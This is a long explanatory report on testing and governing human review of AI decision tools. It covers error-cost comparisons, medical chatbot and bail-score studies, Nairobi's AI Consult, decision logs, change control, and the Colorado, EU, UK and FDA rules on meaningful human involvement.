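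| Per 100 cases | Environment A | Environment B |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs kept | 89.1 | 81 |
| Wrong outputs corrected | 1 | 6 |
| **Right decisions** | **90.1** | **87** |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 9 | 4 |
| Right outputs overturned | 0.9 | 9 |
| **Cost of the mistakes** | **45.9** | **29** |

A produces more right decisions, but B's mistakes are less serious overall if accepting a wrong output is five times as bad as overturning a right one, as the last row assumes. With weights of 5 and 1, A's mistakes total 9 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 45.9, and B's total 4 × 5 + 9 × 1 = 29. B's total is lower whenever accepting a wrong output is more than 1.62 times as bad as overturning a right one.

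To get its cost down to 29 without changing its environment, the first office would need a model that is right almost 94% of the time. If the model were right more than about 96.5% of the time, though, A would have the lower cost, because few wrong outputs would be left to correct and B's reviewers would still overturn a tenth of the right ones. The best settings for one model may therefore not be the best for its successor.

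### Models that do better without their users

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues) measured a gap of this kind with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios, named conditions that might explain the symptoms, and chose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants had help from a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches and their own knowledge.

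Given the full scenarios, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, and the control group's odds of success were 1.76 times theirs. The gap between the models alone and people using them was smaller for choosing the level of care. The models alone chose correctly in 56.3% of cases and people using them in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group.

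The transcripts show that both users and models contributed to the problem. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66–73% of the conversations, partly because users left out symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with an incomplete description. Users then often failed to pick out the right suggestion from those the model offered. In one case, two people described the symptoms of the same kind of brain bleed in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

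Part of the gap may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one relevant condition, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average, so they had few chances to name a relevant one.

Two tests without real users failed to predict how well people would do with the models. On some topics, the models answered more than 80% of medical exam questions correctly, while people using them scored below 20% on the matching scenario. The researchers also had a second language model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, and their results on a given scenario had no relationship to how well real people did on it. A deployer that tests a chatbot on simulated users could therefore misjudge both how well people will do on average and which scenarios they will find hardest.

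*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the stage that tests on ready-made cases leave out, when patients describe their own problems. It cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the referral letter and the patient's account were enough to reach the eventual diagnosis in 66 cases. Much of the doctor's work is therefore already done when a test gives the model a complete written history.

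Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and newer models would probably do better on the scenarios when tested alone. It is unclear whether people using them would also do better, although a model that asked good questions might recover some of the missing symptoms. The participants were laypeople, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about nurses or caseworkers.

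Studies of people and AI working together also find a shortfall on average, but a much smaller one. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. The combination scored 0.23 standard deviations below whichever of the two did better alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39 below). Combining them improved performance when people were better than the AI at the task and worsened it when the AI was better.

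For generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step, so errors may remain.

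AI thus usually helps people, but less than it could. Neither average predicts what will happen in a particular office, because more than 90% of the variation in the 2026 results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. "The better of the two" is also a demanding benchmark for a hospital or court that cannot let the AI decide alone. Comparisons between environments that keep a person in charge are more useful to such institutions.

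### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, changed how a language model's advice reached its staff. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually detailed account of the work and describes two versions of the tool, AI Consult. Several of the researchers worked for Penda and several for OpenAI, which makes the model.

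In the first version of the tool, from February 2024, clinicians clicked a button when they wanted feedback. Penda's quality team reviewed the feedback in 100 random cases, scored it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 85 of them, and found none of it harmful. The tool would have passed a test of its outputs. But clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits, and the reviewers found many cases in which clinicians had ignored correct and useful advice.

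The second version, from January 2025, runs in the background and checks the record whenever the clinician finishes an important field. A green tick means no concern. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern that the clinician may open or ignore. A red pop-up marks a serious concern that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

Much of the development work concerned timing and thresholds. Penda first considered checking the record when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but in testing, clinicians had often already told the patient the next steps and found it awkward to take them back. In another fault, acknowledging a red alert triggered a new check of unfinished notes, which could produce another red alert. Penda also had to relax the threshold for incomplete patient histories, because clinicians could not realistically write as much as the alerts required. It chose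 GPT-4o partly for speed, since slower reasoning models might have given better advice too late.

Penda gave the second version to half of its clinicians and compared 39,849 visits across 15 clinics, with and without it. Independent physicians judged the records. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. The benefit grew after Penda began actively encouraging clinicians to use the tool. Among clinicians who had the tool, the share of visits with an initial red alert fell from 45% to 35%.

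Korom and colleagues interpret the drop in red alerts as learning. Clinicians may also have learned what to write to avoid an alert. The physicians judged care from the written record, so a tool that prompts fuller notes could improve the ratings more than the care itself. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that was not significant.

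The study compared having AI Consult with not having it. It did not randomly assign clinicians to the button or the pop-up, or to more or less encouragement, so it can't show how much each contributed. It still gives deployers a strong reason to watch staff use a tool before judging it, because Penda found the loop and the awkward timing only by testing.

### What a test should estimate

A deployer choosing between two environments wants to know how much the decisions and their outcomes would differ if it used one instead of the other, with the same model and the same kinds of cases. If Y(A) and Y(B) are the outcomes a case would have in each environment, then

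effect of switching from A to B = average of Y(B) − average of Y(A).

Nobody can observe the same case's outcome under two decision environments. But randomly assigning cases to the environments makes the two groups similar in other respects, so the difference between their average outcomes estimates the environment's effect. The outcome can be a decision, such as whether a judge sets bail, or what happens afterwards, such as whether the defendant returns to court. A deployer needs to measure both, because staff may change their decisions without anyone being better off.

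A court in Dane County, Wisconsin, ran such an experiment with the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that scores the risk that an arrested person will miss court or commit a new crime. Court staff calculated the scores for every case but gave them to the judge only when the case number was even. Imai, Jiang and colleagues analysed about 1,890 cases from the first year in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). The percentages below come from their counts.

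| | Judge saw the scores | Judge did not see them |
|---|---|---|
| Release on a signature, without cash bail | 74.4% | 74.8% |
| Missed a court date | 29.7% | 29.3% |
| New crime | 27.3% | 28.0% |
| New violent crime | 6.3% | 5.2% |

The scores made little difference overall. They may have led to milder decisions for women and harsher ones for men rated as high-risk, but Imai and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive. The sample was also too small to rule out modest effects. By a simple calculation, the scores could have changed releases by anywhere from a decrease of about 4 points to an increase of about 3.5 points.

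Most earlier research on the tool had tested whether its scores were accurate and fair, so it could not have revealed how little showing them would change decisions. The trial doesn't show why the effect was so small. The judge may already have known the age and criminal history that the scores summarise, or the court may have presented the scores in a way that made them easy to disregard. In Kentucky, a recommendation backed by statute had a large effect on bail decisions even though the risk checklist had not changed. A court could compare two screens or two override rules in the same way, using one for odd-numbered cases and the other for even-numbered cases.

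### When staff change with use

The Wisconsin trial switched the scores on and off for the same judge, who might have carried lessons from the even-numbered cases over to the odd ones. More generally, a reviewer may respond to advice differently after six months than on the first day. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with this problem.

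Comparisons among four groups of reviewers separate four effects. In an invented example, after several months of work, reviewers who never had the AI's advice decide correctly 80% of the time, compared with 86% for those seeing it for the first time, 82% for those who had it throughout, and 77% for those who had it throughout but have just lost it.

- The *global effect* compares having the advice throughout with never having it: 82 − 80 = +2 points.
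- The *immediate effect* compares seeing it for the first time with never having it: 86 − 80 = +6 points.
- The *habituation effect* compares having it throughout with seeing it for the first time: 82 − 86 = −4 points.
- The *skilling effect* compares losing it with never having had it: 77 − 80 = −3 points.

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. A one-day trial of this system would measure a gain of 6 points, but the lasting gain is only 2. The hospital should also worry about outages, when its staff would do worse than if they had never used the system.

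The pattern can suggest a remedy. If the immediate effect is negative but habituation is positive, staff may need practice before they use the tool on real cases. If the advice helps at first but less over time, staff may be accepting all of it or ignoring all of it. Evaluators can't tell which from the numbers alone, so Wang and Baiocchi also recommend interviews.

One proposed design for estimating all four effects randomly assigns some staff to receive the advice throughout, some to work without it, and others to start or stop receiving it at different times. Randomising whether the advice appears in each case is simpler, but it can give a biased estimate. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time, and constant use would eventually make reviewers 20 percentage points more likely to follow it. A trial that shows the advice in half of the cases gives reviewers half the exposure, and they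 become only 10 points more likely to follow it. Per 100 cases, each extra point of agreement corrects 0.9 wrong decisions and reverses 0.1 right ones, which raises accuracy by 0.8 points. The trial would therefore understate the long-run gain in accuracy by about 8 points. If more frequent alerts instead wore reviewers down, the trial would overstate the gain.

The more complicated design needs many staff because it divides them into small groups. In one set of Wang and Baiocchi's simulations, with habituation as strong as in this example, it needed about 175 reviewers to estimate the average effect more accurately than randomising cases did. With habituation half as strong, it needed more than 800. Few courts or wards have that many. A smaller deployer could randomly assign each staff member to work with or without the advice for the whole trial, which avoids mixing the two conditions but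 does not separate the four effects.

Their method assumes that the model stays fixed and that reviewers do not influence one another. If colleagues discuss the tool or compete for the same intensive-care beds, the deployer may need to randomise whole wards or sites.

### What laboratory studies of reliance miss

Most experiments on overreliance ask people to accept or reject an AI's answer on a screen. In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue that this leaves out much of what happens in a clinic. A doctor may follow part of a treatment plan and change the rest, which a yes-or-no measure can't record. A tool that seems helpful in a study may be useless on the ward if its advice arrives after the doctor has placed the order. A tool can also help in ways unrelated to the decision, such as by providing an explanation that a doctor uses to talk a patient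 through a treatment.

Their most important objection is that laboratory studies define mistakes without considering what happens to the patient. If a nurse accepts a wrong sepsis alert, a laboratory study would record overreliance. On the ward, accepting the alert might lead to a blood test that finds a different infection in time to treat it. The same study would record success when a nurse accepts a correct alert, even if no doctor is free to see the patient.

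Sivaraman and colleagues present an argument, not experimental results, but much of their criticism fits how research is done. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments, 20 of which used novices, that measured whether people relied on AI at the right times. Changes meant to improve reliance helped in seven studies, hurt in five and had no clear effect in six, so a deployer can't simply copy a design from the literature.

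Clinical studies have a different gap, which is that most don't report how the AI tool changed the work. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* (Xu, Veillard and Kong, 2026) found measures of workflow or process in only 13 of 275 records (4.7%). That percentage is rough, because the paper relied largely on automatic rules, applied to titles and abstracts, to narrow more than 27,000 records to 275. But even if the true figure were several times higher, most studies would still lack these measures.

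The critique gives good reason to doubt that laboratory results predict what will happen on a ward. It is a weaker argument for giving up controlled tests, because a hospital cannot deliberately give wrong advice about real patients. Sivaraman and colleagues themselves want to keep such measures and make them more realistic. For example, a radiologist in a test could write her report in free text, as she does at work, instead of clicking "agree".

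### A test in five stages

A deployer can begin with tests that cannot harm anyone and move to live cases only after the earlier stages have gone well.

| Stage | What to measure | Failures it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Silent run | Error rates on local cases, alerts per shift, missing data, timing of advice | Broken data feeds, too many alerts, advice that comes too late |
| Simulation with planted errors | Right outputs kept, wrong outputs corrected, time per case | Overreliance, underreliance, confusing screens |
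| Comparison of settings | Decisions, outcomes, cost of mistakes and staff time under each setting | Defaults, timing or override rules that make decisions worse |
| Staged rollout | The same measures by site and by week, and workload | Fading benefits, workarounds, too few staff to respond |
| Monitoring | Rechecked acceptances and overrides, alert numbers, outcomes by group | Changes in patients, staff habits or software |

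In a **silent run**, the model scores live cases but staff do not see the results. The deployer records what the system would have shown and when, what staff decided, and what happened next. If a sepsis alert would have fired at 2:15 a.m. but the doctor had ordered antibiotics at 1:30, the alert could not have helped that patient. A model can rank patients well and still be late in most of the cases it gets right. The silent run also measures how well staff do unaided, which the deployer can no longer observe once everyone has the tool. Because staff see no alerts during the run, it cannot show how they will react to them.

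**Simulation with planted errors.** Reviewers work through old or invented cases on the real screen, with the usual time limit and interruptions. The deployer replaces some outputs with wrong ones and counts how many the reviewers correct. It should also count how many correct outputs they overturn, because a group that distrusts every output would otherwise score very well. The planted errors should resemble mistakes the model made in the silent run, and they should be varied enough that the result doesn't depend on a few cases, as it did in Spillner and colleagues' study.

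If the model is wrong in one case in ten but half of the outputs in the simulation are wrong, reviewers will soon learn to be suspicious. Even at a realistic error rate, they may take more care because they know they are being tested. The simulation therefore probably overstates the share of errors they would catch in normal work, and the difference between two settings is more trustworthy than the result for either one alone.

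To compare settings, the deployer next changes one setting on live cases and keeps the model fixed. For example, it might ask half of its reviewers, chosen at random, to record a judgment before they see the model's advice. It must be able to defend both settings to the people affected. It should decide beforehand how much weight to give each kind of mistake, so that managers aren't tempted to choose whichever measure favours the setting they already like.

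To calculate how many right outputs reviewers keep and how many wrong ones they correct, the deployer also has to know which outputs were right. Sometimes the outcome shows this, as when a patient's blood culture comes back positive. Otherwise, experts who have seen neither the output nor the reviewer's decision can judge a random sample of cases.

**Staged rollout.** Sites adopt the chosen arrangement one after another, ideally in random order, as the cancer clinics did with prompts for serious-illness conversations. Comparing them with sites still waiting helps separate the effect of the tool from that of a bad flu season. This is the first stage long enough to reveal habituation, and the first to put the full load on people downstream, such as the doctors whom nurses call after an alert. The deployer should write down in advance what result would make it stop the rollout.

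After the rollout, the deployer should keep rechecking a random sample of decisions, including those where people accepted the AI's recommendation. It should also repeat the simulation after switching to a new model or making a major change to the screen.

### Why agreement rates mislead

Agreement is the easiest measure to collect, because the software already records how often reviewers accept its output. In the opening example, reviewers agree with the model in 98.1% of cases in environment A and 85% in environment B. A manager who took agreement as a sign of success would choose environment A, where the mistakes are worse.

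Low agreement is not a sign of success either. Suppose that in a third environment, C, reviewers correct only one of the ten wrong outputs and overturn 14 of the 90 right ones. They agree with the model in 85% of cases, as in B, but they make 77 right decisions instead of 87, and their mistakes cost 59 instead of 29.

People can also agree with advice that had no effect on them. If a reviewer would be right 80% of the time alone, the model is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they will give the same answer to a yes-or-no question in

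0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%

of cases, even if she never sees the model's output. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, in *Under what influence*, found agreement of up to 81% across four medical studies with 330 clinicians, but the AI's effect on the quality of their decisions varied greatly. In the MRI study, doctors tended to stick to their first answers, which limited how much good advice could help them.

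A sudden change in agreement is still a useful warning. If agreement rises from 85% to 97% in a month, staff may be overloaded, or the model may have improved. The deployer has to recheck cases to find out which.

### Cost, small samples and poor transfer

A small clinic cannot run a large trial for every menu option, and it doesn't need to. For a reminder that staff can ignore at little risk, a silent run and some monitoring may be enough. The full sequence makes sense where mistakes are serious or hard to reverse, as in detention or drug dosing. Some early stages also take fairly little staff time. If a deployer tests two settings on 200 cases each, at three minutes per case, reviewers spend 20 hours in total, though preparing the cases and agreeing on the right answers may take longer. In the opening example, an office that decides 10,000 cases a year would avoid 1,690 units of harm by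 choosing B over A, equivalent to the harm from 338 accepted errors.

The number of cases a test needs depends on the size of the difference it is meant to detect. To distinguish a setting where reviewers correct 10% of wrong outputs from one where they correct 60%, a deployer needs roughly 20 planted errors in each, or 200 cases per setting if one output in ten is wrong. To distinguish 60% from 70%, it needs about 360 errors per setting, and more if a few reviewers supply most of the answers. Small deployers can therefore use tests to find serious faults, but not to fine-tune the decision environment. They can rarely show an effect on deaths, and may have to pool their data with similar organisations or rely on measures closer to the decision. They should report the range of effects consistent with their data, because a small test may find "no significant difference" even when the true difference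 is large.

Results from online volunteers may not apply to professionals, and results from one hospital may not apply to another. In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that paid online workers tended to gain less from AI than other participants, so experiments with them may understate the benefit. Poor transfer is a reason for each deployer to test with its own staff and cases, and it is just as much a problem for model tests. Epic's sepsis model, for example, performed differently across hospitals. Even a careful local test can go out of date when the staff, patients or software change.

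### What model tests still do better

Testing a model alone is much faster and cheaper than testing people with it. A computer can score 100,000 old cases overnight under ten thresholds, while a simulation with reviewers might cover a few hundred cases. The difference matters most for rare conditions and small groups of people. The National Physical Laboratory measured false face matches for Black women at five thresholds. If the test had included police officers, they would have had to examine a very large number of search results.

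Model tests are also easier to repeat exactly. If a new version does worse on the same cases, the cause is the new version, not a tired reviewer or a different group of staff. A bad enough result can rule out a model before anyone spends time on a simulation. Tests of people also depend on model tests, because a deployer needs to know where the model goes wrong to plant realistic errors and to tell good overrides from bad ones.

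## Recording reviews, controlling changes and meeting the law

Test results apply only to the model, settings and staff the deployer had at the time. If an applicant disputes a decision six months later, the deployer needs to know which settings applied to her case and what the reviewer did with the case. Otherwise, the deployer may be unable to show that anyone reviewed it.

### What a decision log has to contain

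An article on AI governance on Mondaq, a site that republishes lawyers' commentary, points out that organisations use "control" to mean three different things: a policy that promises human review, the working arrangements that make it possible, and the evidence that it happened. A decision log provides evidence that the review took place.

| What to record | What it lets someone check later |
|---|---|
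| Model version and input data | Whether the score came from a faulty record or an old model |
| Score, recommendation and threshold in force | How close the case was to the line, and whether the line had moved |
| The default, and whether the reviewer changed it | Whether agreeing took any action |
| What the screen showed, and when | Whether the reviewer formed a view before seeing the advice |
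| Documents opened and time spent | Whether the reviewer looked at anything besides the output |
| Final action, any reason, and later corrections | What the reviewer did, and whether it held up |

Suppose a letting company uses software that scores rental applicants from 0 to 1,000 and recommends refusing anyone below a threshold. The company refuses a woman who scored 620. When she complains, the company finds one line about the decision in its log: "Declined, D. Reyes, Wednesday, 14:32."

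Two very different reviews could have produced that line. In one, Reyes opened the application at 14:20, saw that the software had linked the woman to an eviction, checked the court record, found that it was accurate and refused her. In the other, the software had already selected "decline", and Reyes confirmed 25 refusals between 14:27 and 14:32. Neither the company nor a court could tell which happened.

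A fuller log of the second afternoon would show that Reyes opened the case at 14:31:48, confirmed the refusal 12 seconds later, and never opened the woman's references or bank statements. It would also show that a vendor update on Monday had raised the threshold from 600 to 640, so her score would have passed the week before. The company would then know to reconsider her application and those of everyone else who had scored between 600 and 639 since Monday.

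A whole day of names and times reveals a little more than one entry. If Reyes's name appears on 25 refusals in five minutes, she can't have spent more than 12 seconds on each, on average. Timestamps can show that a proper review was impossible, as the 1.2-second average did for Cigna's doctors, but not that one took place, because Reyes may have spent a long gap between two entries at lunch. Even a detailed log has this weakness to some extent, since staff can open a document without reading it. A judgment that the reviewer recorded before seeing the advice is better evidence, and so is a reason that mentions something specific to the case.

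Detailed logs also have drawbacks. They let managers watch staff closely, and if managers demand at least a minute per case, staff will leave the window open that long without necessarily reviewing the case. A company that records 12-second reviews is creating evidence against itself, which gives it a reason to record less. Axon's product manager gave a similar reason for not keeping drafts of police reports.

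Legal duties to keep records can counter that incentive, but their requirements vary. Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 12 requires logs of at least the period of use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the match. That minimum is little more than a name and a time, and it would not distinguish between Reyes's two afternoons. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a law on automated decisions that takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires deployers to keep records for at least three years after a decision. It mentions version numbers and change logs as examples, but not thresholds or time spent.

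### Which changes need a fresh test

The threshold of 640 came with an update, and nobody at the letting company chose it. It took effect because no one was responsible for stopping it. Change control means deciding in advance which changes must be tested before they take effect and who can approve them.

| Change | What to test again | Who should approve it |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor update | Scores on recent local cases, including errors by group | The manager who answers for the decisions, with technical advice |
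| New threshold | Missed cases, false alarms and cases per reviewer | The same manager, with the staff who handle the extra cases |
| New default or override rule | Planted errors in a simulation, then a live comparison | The same manager, with someone from outside the team that would save time |
| Fewer staff or more cases | Time per case and the share of cases that staff can review properly | The same manager, before the cut takes effect |
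| New purpose or new group of people | The full sequence of tests | Whoever approved the original use |

Staff cuts are the easiest change to overlook because the model, threshold and default stay as they were when the company tested them. Suppose three reviewers share 120 applications a day and each spends 400 minutes on them, an average of ten minutes per application. If one reviewer leaves and nobody replaces her, the average falls to 6 minutes 40 seconds. If a proper review takes eight minutes, the remaining two can review at most 100 applications properly, and the other 20 get a quick look or none.

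Urgent changes need a faster process. The University of Michigan could not have waited for a trial before switching off its sepsis alerts in April 2020. A deployer can let a named person switch a tool off or restore an earlier setting immediately, then review the decision afterwards. A long queue alone should not qualify a switch to an untested setting as an emergency.

Colorado's law requires vendors to tell deployers about any "material update". The definition expressly includes changes to default settings, but only if they are likely to affect the tool's outputs, performance or stated purpose. Preselecting "decline" leaves every score unchanged, so a vendor could argue that it owes no notice, even though the change may affect more decisions than a new model would. Notice also only has to come "within a reasonable time", so a deployer that wants to test an update first still needs a contract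 term that allows it.

Vendors sometimes switch on features without being asked. Staney (2026) reports in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* that in early December 2026 OpenAI turned on its Dots agents, which can take on continuing tasks, by default for enterprise customers. A customer with no change control would have acquired agents without deciding to.

### How a tool begins to decide

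A tool can move from informing decisions to making them through a series of small changes. In January, the letting company introduces the score as one thing for staff to consider. In March, it sorts applications by score. In June, a manager asks for same-day replies, and in September one of the three reviewers leaves. In November, an update preselects refusal for applications that score below the threshold. Each change has a sensible explanation, and nobody proposes that the software should choose the tenants, but by December staff hardly ever open a reference.

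Reviewers may also become worse at catching mistakes over time, even if nobody changes the settings. Spatola (2026) describes his own experiments in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*. People came to rely more on tools that gave direct answers, and when such a tool later made mistakes, that reliance made them worse at noticing even obvious ones.

To catch this drift, whoever approves a tool should state its role in the approval and set a limit beyond which they must reconsider it. The letting company might require a new decision if staff open the references in fewer than 80% of refusals. A simpler check is to turn the tool off for a day. If staff can't make decisions without it, they are relying on it for more than information.

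### Colorado presumes that a score mattered

The same question often matters in law, because an organisation's duties can depend on whether a person or a machine made the decision. Colorado's law is unusual because it can still apply when a person makes the decision. It applies when a tool "materially influences" an important decision about matters such as jobs, housing, loans or insurance. The tool's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, which it can do by ranking, scoring or recommending. *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026), by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, emphasises that there is no general exemption for decisions that a person reviews.

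A company covered by the law must give notice that it uses the tool. If the decision goes against someone, the company must explain the tool's role within 30 days. The person can then correct inaccurate data and ask for "meaningful human review", to the extent commercially reasonable. According to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), a company that refuses a review because of cost or feasibility must support its refusal with specific evidence.

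Under the statute, the reviewer must have training, the relevant primary evidence, enough information about the tool's purpose, limits and main factors, and authority to change the decision. The reviewer must also be someone who "does not default to the system output". Of the laws discussed here, this one has the wording that comes closest to describing the problem of defaults, but the phrase covers the reviewer's conduct rather than the design of the interface.

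The attorney general's rules, which Colorado adopted on 19 November 2026, put the burden on the employer to prove that a score didn't influence its decision. In the adopted text that Staney quotes, a score or recommendation about a person is presumed to have influenced the decision if the employer reviewed it before or while deciding. In the rules' example, a hiring manager looks at work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each one's AI score. The presumption applies, but she can probably rebut it with evidence of her own review. She can't rebut it if she simply hires the first name on a ranked list.

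The employer's case is stronger if the reviewer independently analyzed substantial other information, had the time reasonably necessary to do so, and had the authority and expertise to reach a different conclusion. It also helps if the decision went against the tool's output. A log that holds only a name and a time proves none of these, except perhaps the last. The rules therefore give companies a reason to keep much better logs than the statute requires.

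Business groups opposed the presumption. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that it treats correlation as causation, because a trained reviewer may reach the tool's conclusion independently. He was objecting to the October draft, which applied the presumption only if the output matched the decision. The adopted wording that Staney quotes has no such condition, so a mismatch no longer prevents the presumption from applying, but it does count as evidence for the employer.

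Crenshaw is right that agreement does not prove influence, but the employer controls the evidence that could distinguish influence from coincidence, and a rejected applicant has almost none of it. The consequences for an employer that loses the argument are also fairly minor. It owes people notices, explanations and a review, but it has not been found to have discriminated.

His other objection, that the presumption weakens the incentive to review carefully, is harder to dismiss. If assembling proof for each decision costs more than sending the notices, employers will send the notices and treat every decision as covered. Careful review then gives them no advantage under this part of the law. A two-step workflow would reduce the cost of proof, because a recruiter who saves her shortlist before the scores appear has a record of her independent judgment for every applicant.

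Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that another factor in the October draft was whether a company's internal materials tell staff to treat the output as authoritative. That factor would cover training manuals and targets as well as screens. According to the same article, a deployer doesn't take on a vendor's duties merely by configuring a tool as the vendor instructs, and the company making the decision keeps its own duties even if a staffing agency runs the tool.

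Colorado's statute excludes tools that people use solely to organise, draft or route information for human review. But the adopted rules cover output that a company uses to filter or narrow what the decision-maker considers, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026). The exemption probably covers software that assigns files to whichever recruiter is free, but probably not software that ranks 400 applicants for a recruiter who then opens only 40 of the files.

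Most of the hospitals, courts and police forces described so far would not have to comply. Organisations covered by the federal health-privacy law are generally exempt, and the state's Department of Law reads the statute as not applying to state and local governments. The rules become final 20 days after publication. Enforcement is uncertain, however, because xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has challenged the statute in federal court. A court order bars the attorney general from enforcing it until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's motion, according to the law firm Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026).

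California's rules take effect on the same day but have the opposite structure, covering a tool only if it substantially replaces human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, lists the three conditions for human involvement: the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it alongside other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. A business that meets all three avoids the rules entirely, so a business with a weak review has much more to gain from describing it as a strong one.

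### European rules on oversight and reliance

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for overseeing high-risk systems between the vendor and the deployer. Article 14 requires the vendor to design the system and its interface so that people can oversee it effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to follow the vendor's instructions.

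These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act plausibly covers defaults, since a preselected refusal is part of the interface and encourages the overreliance that the article addresses. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 mentions time, but a deployer that gives a reviewer 12 seconds has arguably failed to provide the support that Article 26 requires. Under Article 25, a deployer that makes a substantial change not foreseen in the vendor's safety assessment can take on the vendor's duties. A cautious hospital may therefore keep a threshold that doesn't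 suit its patients to avoid taking on those duties.

The EU's data protection law already has rules on automated decisions, and a 2023 judgment extended them to companies that only produce scores. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated how likely a woman was to repay her debts, and a lender then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. In Case C-634/21, the Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to refusal.

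The Court was worried about a gap in protection if the score were treated as only a preparatory step. The lender would have to answer for the decision without knowing how SCHUFA had calculated the score, while SCHUFA would know but owe the woman no explanation. The Court considered how much the score determines the result, regardless of whether a person signs the letter. It didn't specify how strong the lender's reliance on the score has to be, or set a test for the time or authority of the lender's staff. A form that refuses low scorers by default would be good evidence of strong reliance.

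### The UK's test and the FDA's test

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it easier for organisations to automate significant decisions, with stricter limits for sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about these decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards apply when there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone assessing whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, but the Act doesn't mention defaults or the reviewer's time or authority.

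The regulator, the ICO, goes further in its *Guidance on AI and data protection*, which it wrote for the previous law. It says reviewers need the authority and competence to reject a recommendation and must weigh it alongside other factors. If they routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may legally count as solely automated. That would matter for the complaint about IPIC, the Home Office's immigration tool, because staff have to give reasons only when they reject its recommendations.

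The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also considers human review when deciding whether software counts as a medical device. Congress exempted decision-support software if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and the maker does not intend them to rely primarily on the software. In its January 2026 revision of the guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, the FDA says it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions for exemption. In the 2022 version, the FDA expected software to offer more than one option.

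The FDA considers how urgent a decision is, because a clinician who has to act at once may have no time to review anything. But it examines the product the manufacturer intends to sell, not the ward where clinicians use it. A hospital could preselect the recommended order and double each physician's workload, probably without changing the software's legal status.

| Legal test | Defaults | Time | Authority | Who answers for a setting the vendor chose |
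|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado statute and rules | Indirectly, through the reviewer's conduct and some update notices | Yes, as evidence against the presumption | Yes | The company that decides; the vendor owes it documents and notices |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Arguably, as part of the interface | Not named | Yes | The vendor for the design, the deployer for staffing and use |
| SCHUFA judgment | Only as evidence of strong reliance | No | No | The company that produces the score, if others draw strongly on it |
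| UK Act and ICO guidance | Not named | Not named in the Act | In the guidance | The organisation that decides |
| FDA guidance | Not directly | Only the urgency of the decision | No | The manufacturer |

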